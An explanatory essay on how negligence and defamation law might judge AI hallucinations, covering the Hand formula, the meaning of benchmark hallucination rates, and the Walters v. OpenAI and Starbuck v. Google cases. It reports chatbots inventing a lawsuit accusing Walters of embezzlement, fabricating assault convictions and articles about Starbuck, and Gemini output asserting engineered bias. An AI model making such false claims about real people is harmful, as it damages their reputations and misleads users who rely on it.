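# What reasonable care against AI hallucination could mean in measurable terms

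## Reasonable care and hallucination rates: the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Hallucinations have included wrong early-voting dates and court cases that never existed. Someone who suffers a loss because of a hallucination may sue in negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care towards someone they owe a duty to. AI evaluators publish hallucination rates, which give the share of a stated set of outputs that contain a hallucination. A rate describes a model's output over many questions, while a negligence case concerns what one company or person did before one injury. Whether a rate can serve as evidence in such a case depends on how courts define care and how evaluators count errors.

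### The elements of negligence

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which an injured person can sue even without a contract. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, list four elements that a claimant must establish:

- Duty: the defendant owed a duty to act as a reasonably prudent person would in the circumstances.
- Breach: the defendant acted unreasonably and so fell short of that duty.
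- Causation: the breach caused the harm.
- Damage: the claimant did in fact suffer an injury.

Some scholars count five elements of negligence, according to the University of British Columbia's wiki, because they split "cause" into two questions. They ask whether the harm would have happened without the breach, and whether it is too remote from the breach for the law to hold the defendant liable.

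The duty requirement is an obstacle to negligence claims over hallucinations. *Insuring emerging risks* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) defines negligence as a general duty of reasonable care to prevent foreseeable physical injuries, but a chatbot's false statement will often harm someone's finances or reputation instead. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes that American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. He imagines an AI sales agent, built on a model whose developer was careless, that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. Under existing doctrine, the consumer has no negligence claim against anybody. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty to cover models that behave much as a human wrongdoer would. Until they do, a claimant with excellent measurements showing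 that a model is error-prone could still lose for lack of a duty before a jury saw them.

Breach depends on the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires of a person in the defendant's position. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, stresses that the reasonable person is different from the average person. A reasonable driver does not text at the wheel, even though the average driver may occasionally do so. The defendant's own view of the risk does not set the standard either. In the English case of Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), which Rane recounts, a man built a haystack by his neighbour's land and was repeatedly warned that it was a fire hazard, but said he would take the risk. The court judged him by the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. In most cases, the dispute then narrows to whether the defendant left out a precaution that a reasonable person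 would have taken and that would have prevented the harm.

### The Hand formula

No one can take every precaution, because each one uses money, time or effort. The best-known test for which precautions the law requires is named after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

On 4 January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges off a Manhattan pier. The row then broke loose, and one barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole near the bottom of the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat.

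Hand went through more than a dozen earlier decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He explained that there could be none, because the owner's duty depends on three quantities that change with the place and the hour. They are the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

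B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. Hand offered the algebra modestly, as something that might "possibly" bring the idea into relief, and he put no figures into it.

The court applied the test to a single precaution, having a bargee aboard, and considered day and night separately. It held that it was fair to require a bargee during daylight working hours, because the wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly shifting barges about. It left open whether he also had to stay at night, remarking that the barge must not become his prison. A bargee could not have stopped the row from breaking loose, since the tug's men would have ignored any protest from him, so his absence did not reduce the owner's claim for the collision damage. He could have prevented the sinking, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss. P × L therefore has to mean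 the expected harm that the added precaution would prevent. Comparing B with the expected harm of the whole activity, which is larger, would make almost any precaution look compulsory.

For a language model, B might be the burden of checking each answer against a database, including slower replies and useful answers blocked by mistake. A hallucination rate supplies only part of P, which also depends on the chance that somebody relies on the false statement and is harmed by it. Estimating a precaution's benefit requires comparing the rates with and without it. A developer may therefore have taken every worthwhile precaution and still have a model that errs much more often than that of a developer who skipped an easy fix.

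Precautions also come in steps, each with its own cost and benefit. In Ramakrishnan's example, which he uses to make a point about insolvency, a developer chooses among safety regimes costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million, which lower the risk of a catastrophe to 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Under the Hand formula, the $200 million regime is justified only if cutting the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% is worth the extra $150 million.

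### Custom and the state of the art

Few defendants have a record of a Hand calculation, and a more natural defence is that they followed custom, meaning what others in the same industry usually do. Courts accept custom as evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Hand, the Second Circuit considered how much weight that evidence should carry.

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when each lost a barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. The masters of four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The masters of the Montrose and the Hooper heard neither forecast because their private radio sets were out of order and the tugs'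 owner had supplied none. Only one shipping line routinely equipped its tugs with receivers.

The court still held the tugs liable. A suitable receiver cost little, worked reasonably well if someone maintained it, and gave tugs warnings they could get no other way. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent practice, but "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect does not excuse omitting them. That statement was broader than the facts required, since by his own account only some tugs had receivers and there was no custom either way.

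According to Lawfare, an American legal publication, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance helps a defendant but doesn't settle the matter. So even if most developers release models with similar hallucination rates, a court could still find that the whole industry fell short of reasonable care. An inexpensive check that only one developer has adopted is roughly comparable to the radio in the T.J. Hooper case, where the court faulted tugboat owners for not having working radios in 1928, even though most tugs didn't carry them.

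In Carroll Towing, however, Hand allowed that custom might decide whether a bargee had to be aboard at night. Custom also counts for more when the defendant is a doctor or a lawyer, at least in England, where courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable body of the profession would have done.

A state-of-the-art defence can mean that nothing better was feasible when the defendant supplied the product, or that nobody could have discovered the defect at that time. The second meaning applies in European Union product liability law.

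### Strict liability

Reasonable care is a standard for liability based on fault. Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay for harm even after taking all due care, so the claimant doesn't have to prove a breach. Product liability is the usual example. In its strict forms, commercial sellers are liable for injuries caused by defective products, however careful they were.

Whether strict liability applies to language models is unsettled. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, and that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. In England, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product such as a vehicle. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has said it will review the position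 of pure software.

Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that a developer should pay without any proof of fault if its medical chatbot hallucinates plainly inaccurate information. But if the chatbot suggests a reasonable diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, he thinks automatic liability would discourage companies from offering a valuable tool. He would therefore keep the negligence standard but let a jury infer a lack of care from a clear malfunction alone. Under such a rule, a claimant could reach the jury with one bad answer and no statistics. The defence would be more likely to introduce the hallucination rate, as evidence that the failure was rare and the precautions sound.

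### Who owes care

A developer trains a model and makes it available, a deployer uses it in its own product or service, and a user asks it questions and acts on the answers. Each can owe care to a person the model harms, but what each could reasonably have done to prevent the harm differs considerably.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest recent treatment of the subject. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published this legal statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in July 2026. It explains how existing law would probably apply, but it does not bind any court. It is largely a forecast, because very few AI liability cases have reached the English courts.

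The taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, according to the summary of its statement in *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman. These models have so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the one that caused the harm.

A business that builds a narrow tool is more exposed. The taskforce's example is software that helps radiologists read scans. Its maker may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, that radiologists would find them hard to detect and that they would cause harm. An error rate addresses only the first condition. The taskforce also expects courts to treat a customer-service chatbot's output as the business's own statement where the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority.

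In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that careless users, too, are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A professional can be careless by choosing an unsuitable model, failing to check its output, or even not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

When the user suffers the loss, the user's own carelessness can reduce the damages. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the statement's examples of a user who ignores the warnings supplied with a system or fails to step in when errors first emerge. Carroll Towing was a similar case, in which the court first used the Hand formula to measure the fault of a barge owner claiming for the loss of its own barge.

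### What a hallucination rate counts

Evaluators have no equivalent of the four elements. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, note that researchers have not settled on a single working definition of hallucination. Their own definition covers any statement a model makes without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. By that definition, a wrong diagnosis stated flatly would count as a hallucination, but the same diagnosis might not if the model offered it as one of several possibilities and advised seeing a doctor.

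Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method, differ first in what they check an answer against. In some, the model summarizes a document, and the evaluator looks for anything in the summary that the document does not support. Early hallucination tests did this with news articles, and the software company Vectara still runs a public leaderboard based on summaries. Other benchmarks ask factual questions without providing a document and check the answers against real-world facts.

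A model can make either kind of error without the other. If it faithfully summarises a mistaken report, it repeats a falsehood but makes no error against its source. If it adds a true fact missing from the report, it makes an error against its source but says nothing false. A good score on summaries is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot that answers questions from memory, and a court would want the test that most resembles the use in which the harm occurred.

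Benchmarks also differ in the denominator they use to calculate the hallucination rate. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20, meaning that it declines to answer, for instance by replying that it does not know. The model has produced 20 hallucinations, and an evaluator can truthfully report a rate of 20%, 25% or 50%, depending on the denominator. The table compares this model with a more cautious one, which answers 30 questions correctly and 15 wrongly and abstains on 55.

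| Rate as a share of | 60 right, 20 wrong, 20 declined | 30 right, 15 wrong, 55 declined |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 20 of 100 = 20% | 15 of 100 = 15% |
| attempted answers | 20 of 80 = 25% | 15 of 45 = 33% |
| questions not answered correctly | 20 of 40 = 50% | 15 of 70 = 21% |

The cautious model does better on the first and third measures and worse on the second. The first, the share of all questions, is the chance that a question put to the model will produce a false answer. The second, the share of attempted answers, is the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The third, which the benchmark AA-Omniscience uses as its hallucination rate, is how often the model asserts something false when it fails to give the right answer.

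For the Hand formula, the middle figure is often the natural starting point, because relying on "I don't know" seldom harms people. But a deployer weighing a precaution that makes the model abstain more often also needs the count of correct answers, because any correct answers lost to the precaution are part of B.

### Graders, errors and harm

A grader, which may be a person or another model, sorts the answers into right, wrong and declined. The grader usually checks whether each answer matches a reference answer, which can be hard to judge when an answer is only partly right, such as a correct date with a wrong explanation. Grading mistakes directly affect the measured hallucination rate. If the grader marks 5 of the 60 correct answers in the example as wrong, the rate rises from 20% to 25% of all questions, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

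The questions and reference answers can also be flawed. Norman and colleagues wrote 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions and their answers, while the researchers wrote the medical questions from public sources and had a physician supply the diagnoses. They concluded from this experience that hallucination figures lack validity when experts are not involved in the early stages. The paper is a small case study that argues for a position, but its warning is a problem for any party that wants to put a general-purpose score before a court in a medical case.

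An error found in testing, even if graded perfectly, is usually not enough to prove negligence, which usually requires proof of injury. Nobody relied on the error, because the "user" was a test script. VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts* gives the example of a house painter who carelessly drops a bucket of paint. The homeowner can sue if it lands on the homeowner's car, but has no claim if it lands on the painter's own car, even though the painter was just as careless.

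A hallucination can lead to a lawsuit only if somebody reads the false statement, believes it, acts on it and loses something that the law protects. A voter who receives the wrong date for early voting may lose her vote unless she checks with the election office, but a benchmark would score the reply the same whether or not she checked.

The claimant must also show that the breach caused the harm, which can be hard when nobody can reconstruct why the system produced its answer. A&O Shearman reports that the English taskforce suggests simulations comparing different inputs or guardrails could help to prove causation, and that a court may draw inferences where the defendant failed to keep relevant records. A test of the same system with and without the missing safeguard would then be evidence of both breach and causation.

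## Walters v. OpenAI: care shown by effort and warnings

Ordinary negligence law seldom covers harm to reputation, but defamation law lets people sue over false statements that cause it. In Georgia, even a private individual must prove that the publisher was at least negligent. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia trial court therefore had to consider what would count as reasonable care by ChatGPT's developer. OpenAI won on 19 May 2025. As evidence of care, it pointed to its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users.

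### The conversation of 3 May 2023

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. He had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. The account below comes largely from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024).

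Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied, correctly, that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an offline version with little information about events after 2021. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT produced a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. He asked once more, and the summary named the treasurer as Mark Walters. ChatGPT eventually produced the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that did not exist. Walters had never been the treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

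Riehl had the real complaint and knew that Walters had never managed the foundation's money. He searched online, found nothing, and called the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the story was invented. This took about 90 minutes, and Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each typed the same words into ChatGPT, but neither got the accusation again.

The two sides disagreed about how much Riehl believed the output. OpenAI cited his testimony that he knew at once that the summary was wrong. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, cited other parts of the testimony, in which Riehl called the statements "very convincing" and said he did not know they were false until he spoke to Gottlieb. The court accepted OpenAI's account.

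### Three grounds for the ruling

Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment, which means that she decided the case without a trial because Walters lacked the evidence to win one. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, separates three independent grounds:

- Meaning: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output as stating actual facts about Walters, so it was not defamatory.
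- Fault: Walters had not proved negligence. Nor had he proved "actual malice", the higher standard for public figures, which requires that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
- Damages: Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual harm. He could not obtain punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

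Any one of these would have ended the case. Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, so proof of negligence alone would not have been enough. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that the opinion offers only limited guidance on when developers might be liable. The negligence ruling is still a useful example of what a judge will accept as proof of a developer's care.

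### The reasonable publisher

OpenAI took its test of negligence from *Gettner v. Fitzgerald*, a 2009 Georgia appeals decision, and Cason applied the same test. A defendant must act as a reasonable publisher in its position would, with the skill and experience that members of its profession normally exercise. Under *Gettner*, the profession sets the standard "to a substantial degree", and a plaintiff would normally prove its customs through an expert. Custom therefore counts for more than it did in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the court was willing to find a whole trade careless.

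OpenAI's expert, Dr Christopher Jules White, gave evidence on four points:

- Training: OpenAI trained its models on enormous amounts of data and then adjusted them using human feedback on their answers.
- Standing: OpenAI was one of the world leaders in the field, with models that "continually top various benchmarks".
- Warnings: OpenAI repeatedly told users that ChatGPT could produce false information.
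- Limits: all the major language models hallucinate, nobody can predict every error, and it is "not technically feasible" for a developer to monitor the accuracy of answers as the model generates them.

According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters offered no deposition testimony, documents or expert report in response to show negligence. In his brief, he asserted that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although it had, and that a jury should decide the question anyway.

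Cason found that Walters had identified no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. She relied on White's opinion that OpenAI "leads the AI industry in attempting to reduce and avoid mistaken output", a passage that the law firm Benesch quotes. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, reports that she adopted all of the company's arguments.

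### No hallucination rate

Neither OpenAI's brief nor Walters's gave a hallucination rate, and none appears in the passages of the order that Goldman and the law firms quote. White's evidence described what OpenAI had tried and how it ranked, not how often ChatGPT was wrong.

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024), written for a New York University law clinic that supported neither party, did give the court some hallucination rates. It cited a study that found fabricated citations in 55% of outputs from GPT-3.5 and 18% from its successor, GPT-4. Another study, which tested requests for medical literature, found hallucinated references in 39.6% of outputs from GPT-3.5, 28.6% from GPT-4 and 91.4% from Google's chatbot Bard. A broader benchmark found hallucinations in 19.5% of ChatGPT's outputs.

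The Bard comparison shows why a ranking is poor evidence of care. On that test, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it was well ahead of Google, even though more than a third of its older model's outputs contained invented references. The figures would not have proved Walters's case either, because they mostly concern academic references and none measures how often ChatGPT produces false criminal accusations against named people. An expert might have argued that inventing a journal article and inventing a lawsuit are the same kind of failure, but Walters had no expert.

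### Releasing a model known to err

At the hearing, Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was negligent because a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. He had good evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

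Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being strictly liable for every error, however much care it took. Musser and colleagues had warned of the same result, because many computer scientists believe that developers can reduce hallucinations but never eliminate them.

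Walters proposed only one precaution, keeping ChatGPT off the market. Under the Hand formula, the burden of that precaution is the loss of everything useful ChatGPT does, and Walters did not try to show that the expected harm was greater. The court was right that knowing a model sometimes errs is not enough to decide which is greater.

However, releasing a model could still be negligent. A model might do so much harm and so little good that a reasonable developer would withhold it. More often, a developer could release the model with some restriction, such as a block on unsupported claims that a named person has committed a crime. If a court found a developer negligent for omitting such a restriction when it was easy to add, the court would not be imposing strict liability, because a developer that added it would not be liable. Cason rejected liability for every error, but she did not have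 to decide whether a particular error rate was too high.

### A market leader judged by custom

Goldman objects that OpenAI is so dominant that it "essentially sets its own industry standard". He argues that it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers without its resources may not. Musser and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's tools had 76% of the market for large language models. When one company has that large a share, the industry's customary practice is close to that company's own practice.

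Part of the problem in *Walters* was the one-sided evidence. *Gettner* refers to the skill of a profession, which doesn't limit the evidence to the practice of its largest member. A plaintiff could call a researcher or a competitor's engineer to describe a better method. Goldman expects expensive disputes over this, including over whether a defendant should have adopted a new or niche technique that works better than the usual ones.

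His objection is stronger when no developer has adopted the precaution. If the profession largely sets the standard, a plaintiff will struggle to show that reasonable care required a check that every developer omits, even a cheap one. The whole industry could then have a high hallucination rate without any company being negligent. Treating effort as evidence of care makes this worse, because a company can spend heavily on reducing errors in general and still omit the cheap step that would have prevented a particular injury.

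### What warnings do

Riehl had received several warnings. OpenAI showed users one when they signed up or logged in, told them in its terms of use to evaluate the accuracy of output, including by human review, and stated below the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The warnings helped OpenAI on two of the three grounds. They affected how a reasonable reader would understand the output, and Thyagarajan's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that they were also part of the court's finding that OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

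A warning of this kind doesn't change the hallucination rate, but it can reduce the chance that somebody relies on a false answer. Riehl did check, but it is hard to credit the warnings for that, because he had the real complaint in front of him, had seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" answers before, and knew Walters personally. He also testified that he disbelieved the most specific warning he got, ChatGPT's statement that it had no internet access, because its later answers convincingly implied the opposite. An employer looking up a job applicant would see the same line below the text box but would have none of Riehl's other reasons for doubt.

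The general warning also appears with both true and false answers, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. If they check everything, they lose much of the time the chatbot saved them. To that extent, the warning shifts the work of preventing harm from the developer to the user. This can be sensible when the user can check easily, as Riehl could with the complaint, but many users have no document to compare the answer with.

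The person whose reputation is at stake has even less protection. Walters did not take part in the conversation and had no chance to correct it. Musser and colleagues point out that third parties never agree to a chatbot's terms of use. They also quote the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who observes that a newspaper cannot escape libel suits by printing a front-page notice that it may publish inaccurate information.

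Warnings may also lose their effect as models improve. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 documentation that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are false and users check 80% of all answers, so that 4% of answers are both false and unchecked. If a better model gives false answers only 5% of the time but users check only 20% of answers, the share is still 4%, and users are misled as often as before.

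A developer that counts warnings as part of its care could test whether they work by showing the same false answer to two groups of users, one with the warning and one without, and counting how many in each group check the answer before acting. Neither side in *Walters* offered such an experiment in its brief.

AEI (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the ruling gives developers the right incentives by encouraging them both to warn users repeatedly and to work on reducing errors. The incentive to warn is clear, since a warning costs almost nothing, but the incentive to reduce errors is weaker. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, this kind of litigation is moot. A developer that has already posted its warnings would then gain no further legal protection by making its model more accurate.

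### Whether live checking is infeasible

White gave two reasons why OpenAI could not check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them. The first, a technical one, was that the model writes in near real time and the meaning of a request depends on its context. The second was that any attempt to intervene would undercut the benefits of a system that produces new text in seconds. The second reason involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy, so a court would want to know how many seconds a check adds and how many false statements it stops.

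The technical argument is convincing if checking means having people review every answer or verifying every sentence, but much less so for narrower checks. Musser and colleagues describe filters that screen a model's output before the user receives it, and report that OpenAI appears to have used them for statements about particular people. A filter can block a known falsehood, but it cannot establish whether a new claim is true.

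Looking a claim up on the web comes closer to fact-checking. In February 2023, three months before Riehl's conversation, Microsoft announced that it was adding technology like ChatGPT's to its Bing search engine. OpenAI had released its own search tool, SearchGPT, by the time it filed White's evidence in November 2024. Chatbots that search the web before answering are now common, so a developer could not credibly tell a court in 2026 that speed rules out all checking. It could still argue that searching does not guarantee a correct answer. How much such mitigations achieve is a separate question. Courts judge care by what was feasible at the time, so the tools of 2026 do not prove that OpenAI was careless in 2023.

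A developer could run the check only when a draft answer accuses a named person of a crime, and withhold the accusation if the search finds no support. Most users would never notice the delay. The burden would include true accusations that the system wrongly withheld, which the developer could count by testing the system on well-documented convictions.

### Evidence a better-prepared plaintiff could have brought

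Musser and colleagues suggest borrowing the "reasonable alternative design" requirement from product liability law. The plaintiff would have to identify a design that was technologically feasible and a "marketable reality" when the developer built the model, and that would have prevented the harm. They doubt that OpenAI could have prevented the output about Walters, given the imperfect methods for controlling hallucinations.

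ChatGPT first replied, correctly, that it could not open the link. OpenAI knew that this version could not open web pages, so it might have added ordinary software that gave the same reply whenever a user asked the model to read a link. Riehl would then have received a second refusal instead of the embezzlement story. Neither party raised this possibility in its brief, but an expert could have tested it by giving the same version of ChatGPT several hundred links, with and without the software, and counting how often it invented a document.

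OpenAI also stressed that Riehl and Walters had failed to reproduce the accusation the next day, but two attempts are weak evidence. Even if the same words produced the accusation in one conversation out of five, two independent attempts would both miss it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). An expert who had run the conversation 300 times without seeing the accusation would have given OpenAI much better evidence, because that result would put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

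A plaintiff could also have measured error rates for named people. An expert might select 1,000 real people about as well known as Walters, ask ChatGPT whether anyone has sued them, and count the conversations that produce a false accusation. Even a very low rate could matter at ChatGPT's scale. At one false accusation per 100,000 conversations, 10 million such conversations a week would produce 100 false accusations. A developer can build one filter for all those conversations, so a court should compare its cost with the total harm it would prevent.

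A plaintiff could have used results from rival models to test the claim that OpenAI led the industry, but those results might well have supported it, as the comparison with Bard did. A comparison with OpenAI's own GPT-4 looks more promising for a plaintiff. OpenAI had published its documentation for GPT-4 in March 2023, and in the citation study GPT-4 fabricated far less than the model Riehl used, which would be evidence that a lower rate was achievable at the time. OpenAI could have answered that GPT-4 cost more to run, and the plaintiff would still have needed to show that GPT-4 was also better on questions about people.

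The most relevant figures may be in a developer's files, since it can test each version before release. A plaintiff can ask for them in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and later plaintiffs may benefit if the court makes them public. In *Walters*, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) opened the sealed parts of the record at the New York University clinic's request, after neither party objected. Walters's claim would have failed even with this evidence, because he had admitted that the false accusation did him no harm.

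## Starbuck v. Google: care after a developer has been told of an error

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, says he complained to Google repeatedly for almost two years that its models were generating false statements about him. By contrast, nobody had warned OpenAI that ChatGPT might generate an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, and Walters never asked for a correction. Starbuck sued Google for defamation in the Delaware Superior Court in October 2025. On 24 July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case, so he can now seek evidence of what Google did with his complaints.

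### What Starbuck says he told Google

This account comes from Starbuck's complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), and no court has yet tested it. In December 2023 he found that Google's chatbot, Bard, was linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and citing articles that did not exist. It had also produced arguments for executing him. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagging Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and he emailed her the details. He posted again on 22 February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help and had just resigned. His lawyers sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal support team confirmed receipt.

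The lawsuit concerns 22 later statements, which Google's newer models Gemma and Gemini produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. According to these statements, several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, he had been convicted of assault, and he had shot a man in a Nashville car park. Four statements place him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, a day he says he spent in Tennessee. The models cited invented articles for many of the claims, some attributed to real journalists.

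Starbuck also relies on the models' output about themselves. Gemini's output said that 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about him and attributed this to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against Google's political opponents. This is poor evidence because a language model does not normally have access to its own usage records or its developer's motives. Starbuck himself says that Bard's output falsely reported that Google had apologized to him.

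### What the judge decided

A Delaware court dismisses a claim at this stage only if the claimant could not possibly succeed on the facts alleged (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*), so Judge Meghan Adams did not decide whether those facts were true. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, that he had suffered damage, or that Google had acted with actual malice.

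As in *Walters*, actual malice means knowing or reckless falsehood. A public figure must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. When the defendant is a company, the public figure must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. Both sides accepted for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure.

On the first point, Adams accepted the figure of 2.8 million users for the time being. She also relied on two people who had approached Starbuck in 2025, one of whom believed, because of Google's AI, that Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot. His allegations of emotional distress were enough to satisfy the damage requirement.

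The lawyers' letters mattered most on actual malice, because they came before all 22 statements. Adams held that the letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who police the models' output, and that those people might then have done nothing. She distinguished *Walters*, in which the court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. That court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer to Riehl would probably be false.

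The judge left most of the difficult questions for later. Neither side had filed the letters, so she did not know what they said. She left open who at Google read them and what disclaimers users saw. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but she found no authority requiring him to do so yet. Google assumed for this motion that a model's output can be defamatory, so she did not rule on that question. The decision therefore does not establish that developers have a duty to correct their models after a complaint.

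### Carelessness and actual malice

Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have done with a complaint, while actual malice depends on what particular people knew or suspected. Suppose a company never reads a precise, well-documented complaint because nobody monitors its complaints address. The claimant has a good case in negligence but a poor one on actual malice, since nobody responsible knew the statement was false. If an engineer reads the complaint, confirms that the accusation is false and doesn't change the model, the claimant may be able to prove both. If the engineer installs a well-tested filter and one repetition gets through, both become hard to prove.

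Adams noted that courts can infer actual malice from a fabricated story, and she counted the invented sources in Starbuck's favour. The inference makes sense for a newspaper, where someone must have made up the source. A language model can invent an article without anyone at the developer intending or knowing it, so an invented source is weak evidence of malice until someone reports it.

### Wolf River Electric and other claims against Google

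Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence of lost business, which Walters lacked. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had seen in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no such lawsuit existed.

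The claim appeared in an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the ordinary search results. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River's executives tried to correct the claim with Google's tools and failed. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that the company sued in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025 and that the case moved to federal court. The case was still undecided when The Star covered it that November.

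If the courts treat Wolf River as a private figure, it should need to prove only negligence. The complaint alleges that none of the pages the overview linked to mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general, so Wolf River could plausibly argue that Google should have compared the summary with those pages before showing it. Google could have done this without knowing anything about Wolf River in advance.

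In a more recent case resembling Starbuck's, James Keene, a former FBI operative, sued Google over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his claim proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed a new version of the suit on 14 October. He says that he first complained on 27 May 2025 and Google privately apologised, but that on 15 June 2026, 384 days after that complaint, an overview again said he was serving life.

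In Germany, publishers sued Google over an AI Overview that linked them to an alleged fraud. Google relied on a rule that protects a passive platform unless it fails to act after being notified of an obvious violation (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). The Munich court treated the overview as an independent answer rather than a list of search results, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The publishers could also show that a similar overview appeared after they had sent Google a formal warning. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google will appeal.

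### Why notice changes the question

A general hallucination rate is of little use in these cases. Suppose a model makes a false accusation in one of every 100,000 conversations overall, but in 30 of every 100 conversations about one man. A benchmark of several thousand questions will probably contain none about him, so the developer would get the same score whether or not it removed the falsehood.

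Notice also affects both sides of the Hand formula. Before any complaint, a developer that wants to prevent false accusations has to look for them among everybody whose name a user might type. A complaint identifies the person and the statement, which removes the cost of that search. The probability of harm is also higher, because a falsehood that a model has produced in answer to an ordinary question may well recur. A developer may be able to afford a check for the people who have complained even if running it for everyone would be too expensive.

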